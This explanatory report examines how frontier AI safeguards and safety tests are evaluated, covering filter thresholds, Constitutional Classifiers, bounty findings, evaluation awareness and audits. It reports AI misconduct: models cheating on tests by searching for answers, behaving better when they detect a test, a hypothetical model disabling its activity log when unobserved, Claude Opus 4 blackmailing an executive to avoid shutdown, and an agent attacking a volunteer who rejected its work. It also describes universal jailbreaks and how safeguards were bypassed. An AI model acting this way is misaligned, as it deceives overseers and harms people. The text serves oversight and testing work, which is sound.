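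The field also has no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI. The report recommends giving separate results for each major way a model is offered, not one set per model. Model A's developer would therefore need separate results for the public version and for the version with looser filters that it offers to water companies' security staff.

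### Two errors and one threshold

A filter can let harm through, or it can block a harmless request, which is a false refusal. Most filters score each exchange for how dangerous it looks and block anything above a threshold. Suppose testers give Model A's filter 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless questions about security and biology, and try three thresholds:

| Block scores above | Harmful requests let through | Harmless questions refused |
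| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 200 (20%) | 8 (0.8%) |
| 50 | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
| 20 | 10 (1%) | 190 (19%) |

The test plan for Model A allowed at most 50 false refusals in 1,000. The lowest of these thresholds that meets that limit is 50, which lets through 5% of harmful requests. Both error rates must be measured at the same threshold. Otherwise a developer could sell the product with a threshold of 80 and quote its 0.8% false refusal rate alongside the 1% of harmful requests that get through at 20, as if one filter had achieved both.

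Anthropic was very cautious when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model, which made a false refusal less of a problem for the user. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it in August, and that the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. The announcement gave no matching figure for harm let through, only an assurance that the new filter would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

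Retraining can reduce both the number of harmful requests a system allows and the number of harmless ones it refuses, whereas moving a filter's threshold reduces one error and increases the other. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. False refusals may therefore result from a poor filter, even when the developer attributes them to the need for safety.

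### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented tests of a filter began with *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The filter was meant to stop universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and a universal one works on nearly all the harmful requests in a field, so a novice could use it for every stage of a weapons project.

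The "constitution" is a written list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as ways to acquire restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers of each kind, and other programs varied their wording and language. Sharma and colleagues trained an input filter on the resulting text, along with an output filter that could stop an answer midway. If a new danger appeared, they could edit the list and retrain the filters.

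Researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype AI model with safeguards, and an estimated 183 took an active part. Each tried to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

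However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues built an improved version with filters trained to block chemical-weapons content. They capped its false refusals and chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within that cap. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without the filters. The filters increased the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. These figures are often quoted alongside the thousands of hours people spent attacking the prototype, but the improved version was tested only against automated attacks.

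The trial also showed how easily such tests can mislead. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until the researchers found that the surrounding software had let through up to 128 tokens after the filter was triggered. The choice of questions also matters. Only four reports got past the filters on the hardest question, while more than 30 did on the easiest, so a developer could make its safeguards look much better by choosing harder questions.

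The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), takes much less compute to run. It replaces the separate filters with one that reads the answer together with the request. A quick check runs first, so only suspicious exchanges reach the filter, which needs more compute. In the final system, the quick check is a probe, a small calculation on the model's internal activity that adds almost no compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

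Cunningham and colleagues counted a technique as a high-risk flaw if it got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk flaws | Attack attempts | Flaws per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing (older filters = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older pair of filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
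| One filter reading the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Quick check, then filter | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then filter | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers found one high-risk flaw in the final system in about 1,736 hours of attacks, and no one found a technique that unlocked all eight questions. The savings in computing are clear, but the improvement in security is less certain because one flaw is very little data. If the final system had been as weak as the older pair, testers would have found an average of 3.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version with the quick check, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

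### Filters that fail together

Suppose Model A has an input filter and an output filter, and each misses 5% of harmful requests when tested alone. If their failures are independent, 0.25% of harmful requests (0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400) get past both. If the output filter misses half of the harmful requests that the input filter misses, 2.5% (0.05 × 0.5, or one in 40) get past both.

Testing the filters separately can't distinguish these cases, because each filter misses 5% of harmful requests in both. The developer has to collect the requests that got past the input filter and count how many the output filter stops. In a test with 1,000 harmful requests, only about 50 would get past the input filter. The output filter would stop 47 or 48 of them if the failures were independent, but only 25 in the bad case. That difference is large enough to distinguish the two cases, though a precise estimate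 would take several thousand requests.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly warns in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) about failures that arise from "components that function correctly in isolation". Filters that share training data and an underlying model tend to miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and a conventional filter were more independent than those of two conventional filters, and that the mixed pair stopped more attacks. A developer choosing a second filter should therefore prefer one that works differently from the first, even if another scores slightly better by itself.

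### Ten million requests a day

Rare harms create a further problem, which has to do with what a flag means. Suppose Model A receives 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. (That is a tenth of the false refusal rate in the threshold test, because most ordinary questions have nothing to do with security or biology.)

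The filter flags 95 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. Only 95 in 50,095 flags, about 0.2%, are right.

The developer therefore can't close an account or call the police based on one flag. It also can't have people check every flag, because at two minutes each that would take about 1,670 hours a day, or more than 200 full-time reviewers. Catching every harmful request would hardly help, since it would add only five correct flags. Cutting the rate of wrong flags to 0.05% would help more, but it would still leave about 5,000 wrong flags a day, and only 1.9% of all flags would be correct.

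A second check on flagged requests helps further. If it recognises 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones, about 90 correct flags and 500 wrong ones remain, so 15% are right. Human reviewers could read these 590 exchanges in about 20 hours. However, five more harmful requests go undetected, because both checks must flag a request before anyone acts. The calculation again assumes independent errors. If the second check flags the same harmless chemistry homework as the first, far more than 1% of the wrong flags will remain.

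### Hours of expert effort

A block rate depends on which attacks the testers tried, so UK AISI also measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the earlier system to answer requests about biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Doing the same with the later system required a new technique and took over seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute expected a novice to need far longer.

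The experts still succeeded, as they had with every system the institute had tested by then. Progress was also very uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, a researcher from the institute said that getting past a model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for some other harmful content. Across different companies' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. More capable models weren't reliably better protected. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort and money developers put into their defences.

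Cyber safeguards have remained vulnerable in 2026. The institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the model's system card as reported by the security company Penligent. OpenAI dealt with the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

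Testers can also measure an attacker's effort in money. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the non-profit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the accompanying technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

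FAR.AI says its test is a minimum standard and that passing it does not certify a model as safe. GPT-5.6, for example, withstood FAR.AI's toolkit soon after skilled people had repeatedly broken its safeguards before launch. Low prices for breaking a model's safeguards are more informative than high ones, because a model that fails for $58 is plainly unsafe against anyone who can spend that much. Low prices also matter to Model A's developer, because its strong filters protect the public much less if an attacker can switch to an equally capable model with weak ones.

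The developer could add a figure for attacker effort to its own requirement. Suppose four outside experts each attack Model A for 100 hours and find no universal jailbreak. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, then by the rule of three it is probably below 3 in 400 per hour, which means an average time to success of at least 133 hours. This estimate applies only to attackers of similar skill, and it is somewhat optimistic because people get better at attacking a system as they learn about it.

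### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find and report flaws. It can bring in many more people than a developer could employ and can continue after release. It is also cheap. The programme that tested the prototype of Constitutional Classifiers paid $95,000 for about 4,720 hours of work, or roughly $20 an hour, whereas a specialist red teamer might charge $150 an hour.

The low price reduces the quality of the testing. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that participants were paid once they had extracted half the detail of an unguarded answer, and might have found stronger attacks if they had had more to gain. The invited attackers also had to demonstrate ethical judgment before taking part, a requirement that criminals don't face. If a bounty programme receives few reports in a month, the safeguards may be strong or the rewards may be too small to attract good attackers, so the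 developer should track hours of effort as well as the number of reports.

The institute and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have said that bounties could be useful for finding bypasses after release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks, even though companies can usually fix them once they know.

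A company that receives a report also has to decide how serious it is, and this can lead to a damaging dispute, as it did in June 2026. The US government learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Three days after Fable 5's release, the government imposed export controls on it and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July.

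Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws and that the technique unlocked only routine defensive work. Anthropic had shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who agreed that the government had overreacted, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in calling the bypass minor, but its comparison with weaker models is the right kind of evidence, because a bypass matters mainly for what it lets attackers do that they couldn't already do.

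Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a technique on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, but a technique that adds nothing to existing tools always gets 0. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it, which makes it harder for a developer to play down an embarrassing report. The scores would still be more credible if an outsider assigned them rather than the company whose model failed.

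### When to test again

Anthropic fixed the reported bypass by training a new filter, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. A repair can therefore stop more attacks while wrongly flagging more harmless requests, and a developer that retests only the reported attack will miss the increase in false alarms. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards.

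After any change, testers should repeat old attacks to check that it hasn't reopened an earlier vulnerability, and try new ones that the engineers haven't seen. OpenAI did both for GPT-6 Astra, replaying jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and running new rounds of automated attacks.

The EU Code requires signatories to repeat their risk assessment before a significant update as well as before release, as CSET explains. Some of the reasons to retest lie outside the company. AISI lists the release of new frameworks for building agents and the discovery of new ways around safeguards among the developments that can make an old result out of date. Model A's developer could put the triggers in its test plan:

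| Event | What to test |
| --- | --- |
| The developer changes the model, a filter, a threshold or the software around them | Old attacks, new attacks and harmless requests |
| Model A gets a new tool, language or type of customer | The safeguards in that setting |
| Someone reports a jailbreak of Model A or a rival | That technique and variations on it |
| A new version does better on a capability test | Whether the original requirement is still strict enough, then all the safeguards |
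| The share of flagged requests suddenly rises or falls | Whether the filter is working, and a sample of recent traffic |
| Three months pass without any of these | A short attack by people new to the system |

A more capable model may need stricter safeguards even if the old ones work as well as before, because each failure could do more damage. For that reason, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 more cautious cyber filters in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the updated filters still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, and that the company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

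System B needs a shorter list, but a small change can matter just as much. If its provider replaces the program that converts CVs to plain text, white text that the old program deleted might reach the ranking model again. The provider should rerun the 473 altered CVs from its test plan, and the 500 pairs that differ only in layout, before any employer gets the update.

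## When a passed test is weak evidence

Model A and System B could each still be dangerous even if they meet every pass mark in their test plans. The testers may not have tried hard enough to make them fail, may have tested a different version from the one on sale, or may have left bad runs out of the report. Model A may also have detected the test and behaved better than usual.

### Low scores from a weak attempt

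A low score on a capability test may reflect poor elicitation, and the details of the runs usually provide some evidence of this. If Model A completes 10% of attack tasks with a budget of 1 million tokens, 16% with 5 million and 24% with 25 million, its score is still rising, so 24% isn't its ceiling. Testers should raise the budget until the score levels off and check a sample of failed runs for refusals and broken tools.

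Testers can also run out of hard tasks. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but couldn't set one without developing more hard tasks. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the trend from earlier models. That judgement is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than a test the model had clearly failed.

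### Leaked test questions

Leaked questions distort capability tests and safety tests in opposite directions. A model that had memorised the biology problems in a capability test would look more dangerous than it is, which would give its developer a strong reason to investigate. Memorising the disguised requests in a refusal test would make the model look safer than it is, and the developer might choose not to investigate.

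The usual check is to write new questions of the same kind. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 school maths problems to match a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though the leading models' scores barely changed.

Suppose Model A refuses 96% of 500 old requests but only 88% of 500 new ones. Chance could move the gap by about 3 points either way, so chance alone doesn't explain an 8-point gap. The new requests might be harder to recognise as harmful. To find out, the testers could give both sets to an older model, trained before anyone published either set. If the older model also does 8 points worse on the new set, a leak probably didn't cause Model A's gap.

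A secret question set doesn't help if a model can find the answers during the test. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that models searched the web for answers in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests.

### The tested version and the one in use

Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day of the model's release, but its observations dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot.

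A small improvement in a model can turn a narrow pass into a fail. Suppose an early version of Model A solves 44 of the 200 laboratory problems (22%) and passes because the limit is 25%. If further training lets it solve eight more, the released version scores 26% and fails. The developer should record exactly which version the testers used and rerun at least the tests with the closest results on the final version.

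One report can also cover several versions of a model. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic describes testing the model as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production. For a test of covert influence campaigns, it reports results from a variant with reduced safety training. These choices are sensible for measuring what the model can do, but a reader who assumed every figure described the product would overestimate some of its risks and underestimate others.

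A test of the released version can miss harm from a version used only inside the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it in a product. Model A's engineers might use it for two months before release, applying fewer filters and giving it access to the company's code. A test that finishes the week before launch comes too late to prevent harm during most of that time.

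### Test conditions and real use

A test can use the right version and still ask it to do the wrong things. Suppose Model A gives harmful help in 0.5% of short conversations and 6% of long ones, in which users have more time to wear down its refusals. Long conversations make up 5% of the test but 40% of real use:

| | Share of long conversations | Overall failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test | 5% | 0.8% |
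| Real use | 40% | 2.7% |

The model would comfortably pass a 1% mark in testing and miss it in practice, although every measurement was correct. Once a product is in use, the developer can easily correct for this by comparing the test with a sample of real traffic by length, language, tools and type of user, then recalculating the result with the real proportions. Before release, the developer has to estimate those proportions from an older product or a small trial.

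A test may also measure something other than what a reader wants to know. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days to see how the model might affect AI research, and stated that it didn't intend the work to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Citing the evaluation as proof of compliance would misuse it.

### Runs missing from the report

Suppose a developer tries eight versions of a filter on Model A, and a certain attack gets past each of them 4% of the time. The developer makes 100 attempts against each version and publishes only the best result. There is about an even chance that at least one version will show a success rate of 1% or lower. Nobody has invented a number, and the engineers may sincerely believe that they picked the best filter. If they tested that filter again on new attempts, the attack's success rate would probably return to about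 4%.

Selective reporting is hard to detect from outside, but there are sometimes signs of it, such as a percentage given without the number of attempts, or the omission of a test that appeared in the previous model's report. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. The best protection is for the developer to give an outsider the test plan in advance and then account for every planned run in the report. Lasting outside access also helps. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers find it harder to choose flattering runs if outsiders can repeat the tests on the same model.

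### Testers who need the developer

An outside tester may depend on the developer for money, for access to the model or for permission to publish. METR's recent work with Anthropic shows how the terms can differ even between the same two organisations:

- The agreement for the Mythos 5.2 evaluation was unpaid. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.
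- For Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.
- For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

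Anthropic didn't use its veto, but a veto can still matter, because a tester who wants access to the next model has a reason to be tactful about this one. Readers also never see the reviews that a developer blocks, so the published ones may be more favorable than average.

Rules on auditors' independence can reduce this pressure. Where no such rules exist, readers should look for a plain statement of who paid for the report, who could edit it and what was left out. A report that omits these details deserves less trust than METR's reports, which disclose some uncomfortable ones.

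### Volkswagen and the official test

Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The outsiders who exposed this fraud found it by accident. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, wanted to show that diesel cars could meet strict American limits on nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs. It hired researchers at West Virginia University, who attached portable instruments to the exhausts of three cars and drove the cars on ordinary roads.

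A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit on the road, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit on rollers in a California regulator's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road as well, which suggested that neither the instruments nor diesel engines in general were the problem.

The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software, but California's regulator tested them again and found emissions still too high. Federal and Californian officials then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed a "defeat device", software that inferred whether the car was being tested from signs such as speed, running time and the position of the steering wheel. The steering wheel was a useful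 sign because nobody steers during a test on rollers. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during tests and reduced them on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide contained it.

Regulators responded by making the test harder to recognise. The US Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it would add tests under conditions a driver might reasonably meet in normal use, but did not publish the details. From September 2017, new car models in the EU also had to pass a test on public roads, which European officials had begun working on before the scandal. The test used portable instruments and covered town, country and motorway driving. It initially allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides.

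### Evaluation awareness

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect tests, but an AI model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. This can happen because tests often have telltale features, such as a famous question, an oddly tidy office or a temptation placed in plain view. Evaluation awareness means that a model behaves differently because it detects a test, though some researchers use the term for the detection alone, which is easier to measure.

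*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is the best measurement so far of how well AI models can tell tests from real use. It is a project by the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, and it uses 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models answered several questions about each record, such as whether someone needed the output or only wanted to assess the model. Each model's score is the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect detection 1.

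The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored highest among that company's models, so later models may well do better.

This is good evidence that models can detect tests when someone asks them to. It doesn't show that they check for tests unprompted, or that they change their behaviour when they detect one. Li and colleagues treat the models' scores as an upper limit on spontaneous detection if the models answered honestly, which nobody has verified. The real conversations in the study came from public collections, which may differ from a company's private traffic.

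Even imperfect detection of tests could badly distort the results. Suppose Model A recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real jobs for tests, which would put it near the top of the range Li and colleagues found. Suppose also that it disables its activity log in 10% of the jobs it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. It would then disable the log in 2% of test runs (20% × 10%) but 8% of real jobs (80% × 10%).

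Evidence on how behaviour changes is more limited. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the researcher peralice reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The effect on Fable 5.2 is large, but peralice chose the most telling change from earlier work, tried it on only that task, and called the results very tentative.

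*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) covers many more models, though much smaller ones. Across 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader. But it fell even lower, to 12.2%, when the prompt insisted that the situation was real, so some models may become more careful when a prompt sounds serious. Several models that seemed good at detecting tests were mostly reacting to the prompt's format. One model's score at detecting tests dropped from 0.68 to 0.51, close to guessing, once Nayan and colleagues separated the format of a prompt from its purpose.

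Developers could do more to measure how a model's belief that it is being tested affects its results. Anthropic reported that in 43% of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked such a belief to a particular choice the model made. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company's system card gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

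Several checks similar to the road test for cars can help. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take a real conversation, delete the last answer and have the new model write a replacement. Li and colleagues found that such conversations still carry traces of the model that wrote the earlier answers, but they are much closer to real use than an invented scenario. AISI has built a tool that imitates a working environment. In its tests for sabotage of safety research, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 could still distinguish tests from real use when AISI asked them to. More realistic scenarios may not be enough, since *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the plausibility of the task mattered more than the realism of the scenario.

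Testers can also run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test, as peralice did, or suppress the model's internal signals that it is aware of being tested. When Anthropic suppressed these signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some cases, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). If none of this works, testers can decline to give a verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

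Monitoring a model after release provides another check, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Tests that overstate danger

Artificial tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it detects that nothing in a simulation has consequences, and *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* warns that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when no real harm seems possible. Bad behaviour under these conditions doesn't reveal much about how a model would act when the harm is real.

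The best-known dispute concerns an Anthropic experiment from 2025. Claude Opus 4, acting as an email agent at a fictional company, learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version it tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was contrived and put the important facts unusually close together. That year, *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, criticised research on AI scheming more broadly. It compared the field with the 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied too much on anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in their subjects.

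The critics are right that a rate of 96% in one carefully built scenario doesn't show how often a model would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office. But play-acting doesn't explain the result well. When Anthropic asked the model to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. The comparison isn't controlled, since nobody assigned those beliefs at random, but if the model had been play-acting, it would probably have blackmailed more often when it thought it was in a test.

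Alongside its 2026 simulations, which were designed to find bad behaviour, Anthropic cites a real incident. After a volunteer at the software project matplotlib rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The incident shows that such behaviour can occur outside a test, though one case can't establish how often it does.

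If a test overstates danger by producing a failure that wouldn't occur outside it, a developer might delay a useful product or add filters that block honest users. Short deadlines make this more likely, since testers have less time to repeat a surprising result. The most useful check is a control condition. Suppose Model A sabotages a rival program in 30 of 100 runs when it is instructed to succeed no matter what, but in 1 of 100 when the testers delete that instruction. The 30% is still worth reporting, because some customers will write such instructions, but any headline that includes it should also include the 1%.

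### A checklist for a published test report

A missing answer to one of these questions is a reason to put less weight on the test result, though it doesn't prove that the product is unsafe.

- What question did the testers set out to answer, and is the developer citing the report for something else?
- Which version did they test, with which safeguards, and do customers or the company's own staff use a different one?
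- How many attempts, what tools and how much computing did the model get, and was its score still rising?
- Could the model have seen the questions in training or found the answers during the test?
- How closely do the tasks match real use, including long conversations and unusual users?
- Did the developer fix the plan and pass mark in advance, and does the report account for every run?
- Who paid the testers, who controlled their access, and who could edit or block the report?
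- Did anyone check whether the model recognised the test, and whether that changed its behaviour?
- If the result is alarming, what happened when the testers removed the pressure or temptation from the scenario?

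## Checking compliance from outside: records, audits and repeat tests

Readers of a published test report have to take most of it on trust. Regulators, auditors and some large customers can check it by reading the developer's internal records, questioning its staff or running the tests again. What they can learn depends on what the law requires the developer to record and how much access they get.

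### The records that the rules require

Under Article 11 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must compile a technical file before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. System B's provider will need one from December 2027. The file must describe the system's purpose, design and training data, how people oversee it, how the provider manages its risks, and any later changes. For someone checking the tests, the most useful part covers the test data, the measures of accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination, and the test logs and reports. The people responsible must date and sign the reports, so an investigator has someone to question and it is riskier to rewrite a bad result later.

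The provider must keep the file for ten years and show it to national authorities on request, but customers have no right to see it. An employer that buys System B gets only the instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy and known limits. For hiring tools and most other listed uses, the provider also certifies its own compliance. Nobody outside the company might therefore read System B's file unless something goes wrong.

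If Model A's developer has signed the EU Code, it sends the AI Office a model report, in which it has to explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable events would undermine that reasoning. The report also covers the evaluations, the safeguards, how the developer decided to go ahead, and the findings of any outside evaluators. If no outsider tested the model, the developer has to justify why.

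The American transparency reports are less detailed, partly because they are public. Large developers in California may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years. Illinois requires a similar report. According to Greenberg Traurig, it includes the steps the developer took to follow its own framework.

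Developers write nearly all of these documents themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a shift away from relying only on self-reporting.

### A safety case for Model A

Test results need an argument linking them to the conclusion that a product is safe. A safety case provides that argument in a structured form. It starts from a claim that the risk is acceptable, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. British law has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

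Model A's developer could build one around the water-plant scenario. The main claim would be that two competent programmers with ordinary accounts and a month to try are very unlikely to get working attack code.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The scenario covers the likely attackers | Interviews with specialists, records of past attacks | Attacks by former plant employees |
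| Disguised requests rarely produce working code | 1,170 new requests without a success | A common trick that the testers missed |
| Monitoring notices requests spread over a month | A month-long trial by a red team | Attackers who use many accounts |
| Customers get the version that the testers tested | Version records, reruns of the closest tests | A later change to the output filter |
| The model didn't behave better because it detected a test | Runs with and without signs of a test | Signs that the testers failed to remove |
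| The developer will notice if any of this changes | Retest triggers, a bug bounty | Reports that nobody reads |

Laying out the argument like this helps an outsider find its weakest point and see how quickly doubts add up. If a conclusion needs six independent claims to be true and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the reviewer should be only about 74% sure of the conclusion (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). Claims that back each other up reduce the problem. For example, an attacker has to beat both the filter and the monitoring, so the main claim might still hold if one of them were weaker than expected.

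Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, follows this pattern. Its longest argument is about misalignment, which roughly means a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argues for eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from some other kinds of misalignment. It then lists ways it could be wrong, such as models detecting tests more often than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, though outsiders will probably give that limited weight.

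A safety case can mislead because its writers usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. A reviewer should therefore start by trying to refute the safety case.

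### Reading documents and interviewing staff

Reading a developer's documents is the easiest outside check, and it can reveal bad reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

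METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field also supported that conclusion. A regulator that recorded only METR's agreement would have missed that the developer's report had failed to justify the conclusion.

Someone reading a report can't tell whether the underlying records are true, so reviewers also question staff. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. The documents included a draft critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team, which is the kind of document a reviewer should ask for.

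An auditor of Model A could separately interview the engineer who ran the biology test and the manager who approved the release, and ask each which result worried them most. If their answers differ, the auditor has something to follow up. Staff may be reluctant to talk, especially if their manager chose them for the interview. The Illinois act offers some help. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that it creates confidential channels for raising safety concerns and protects employees who use them.

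### Sampling the records

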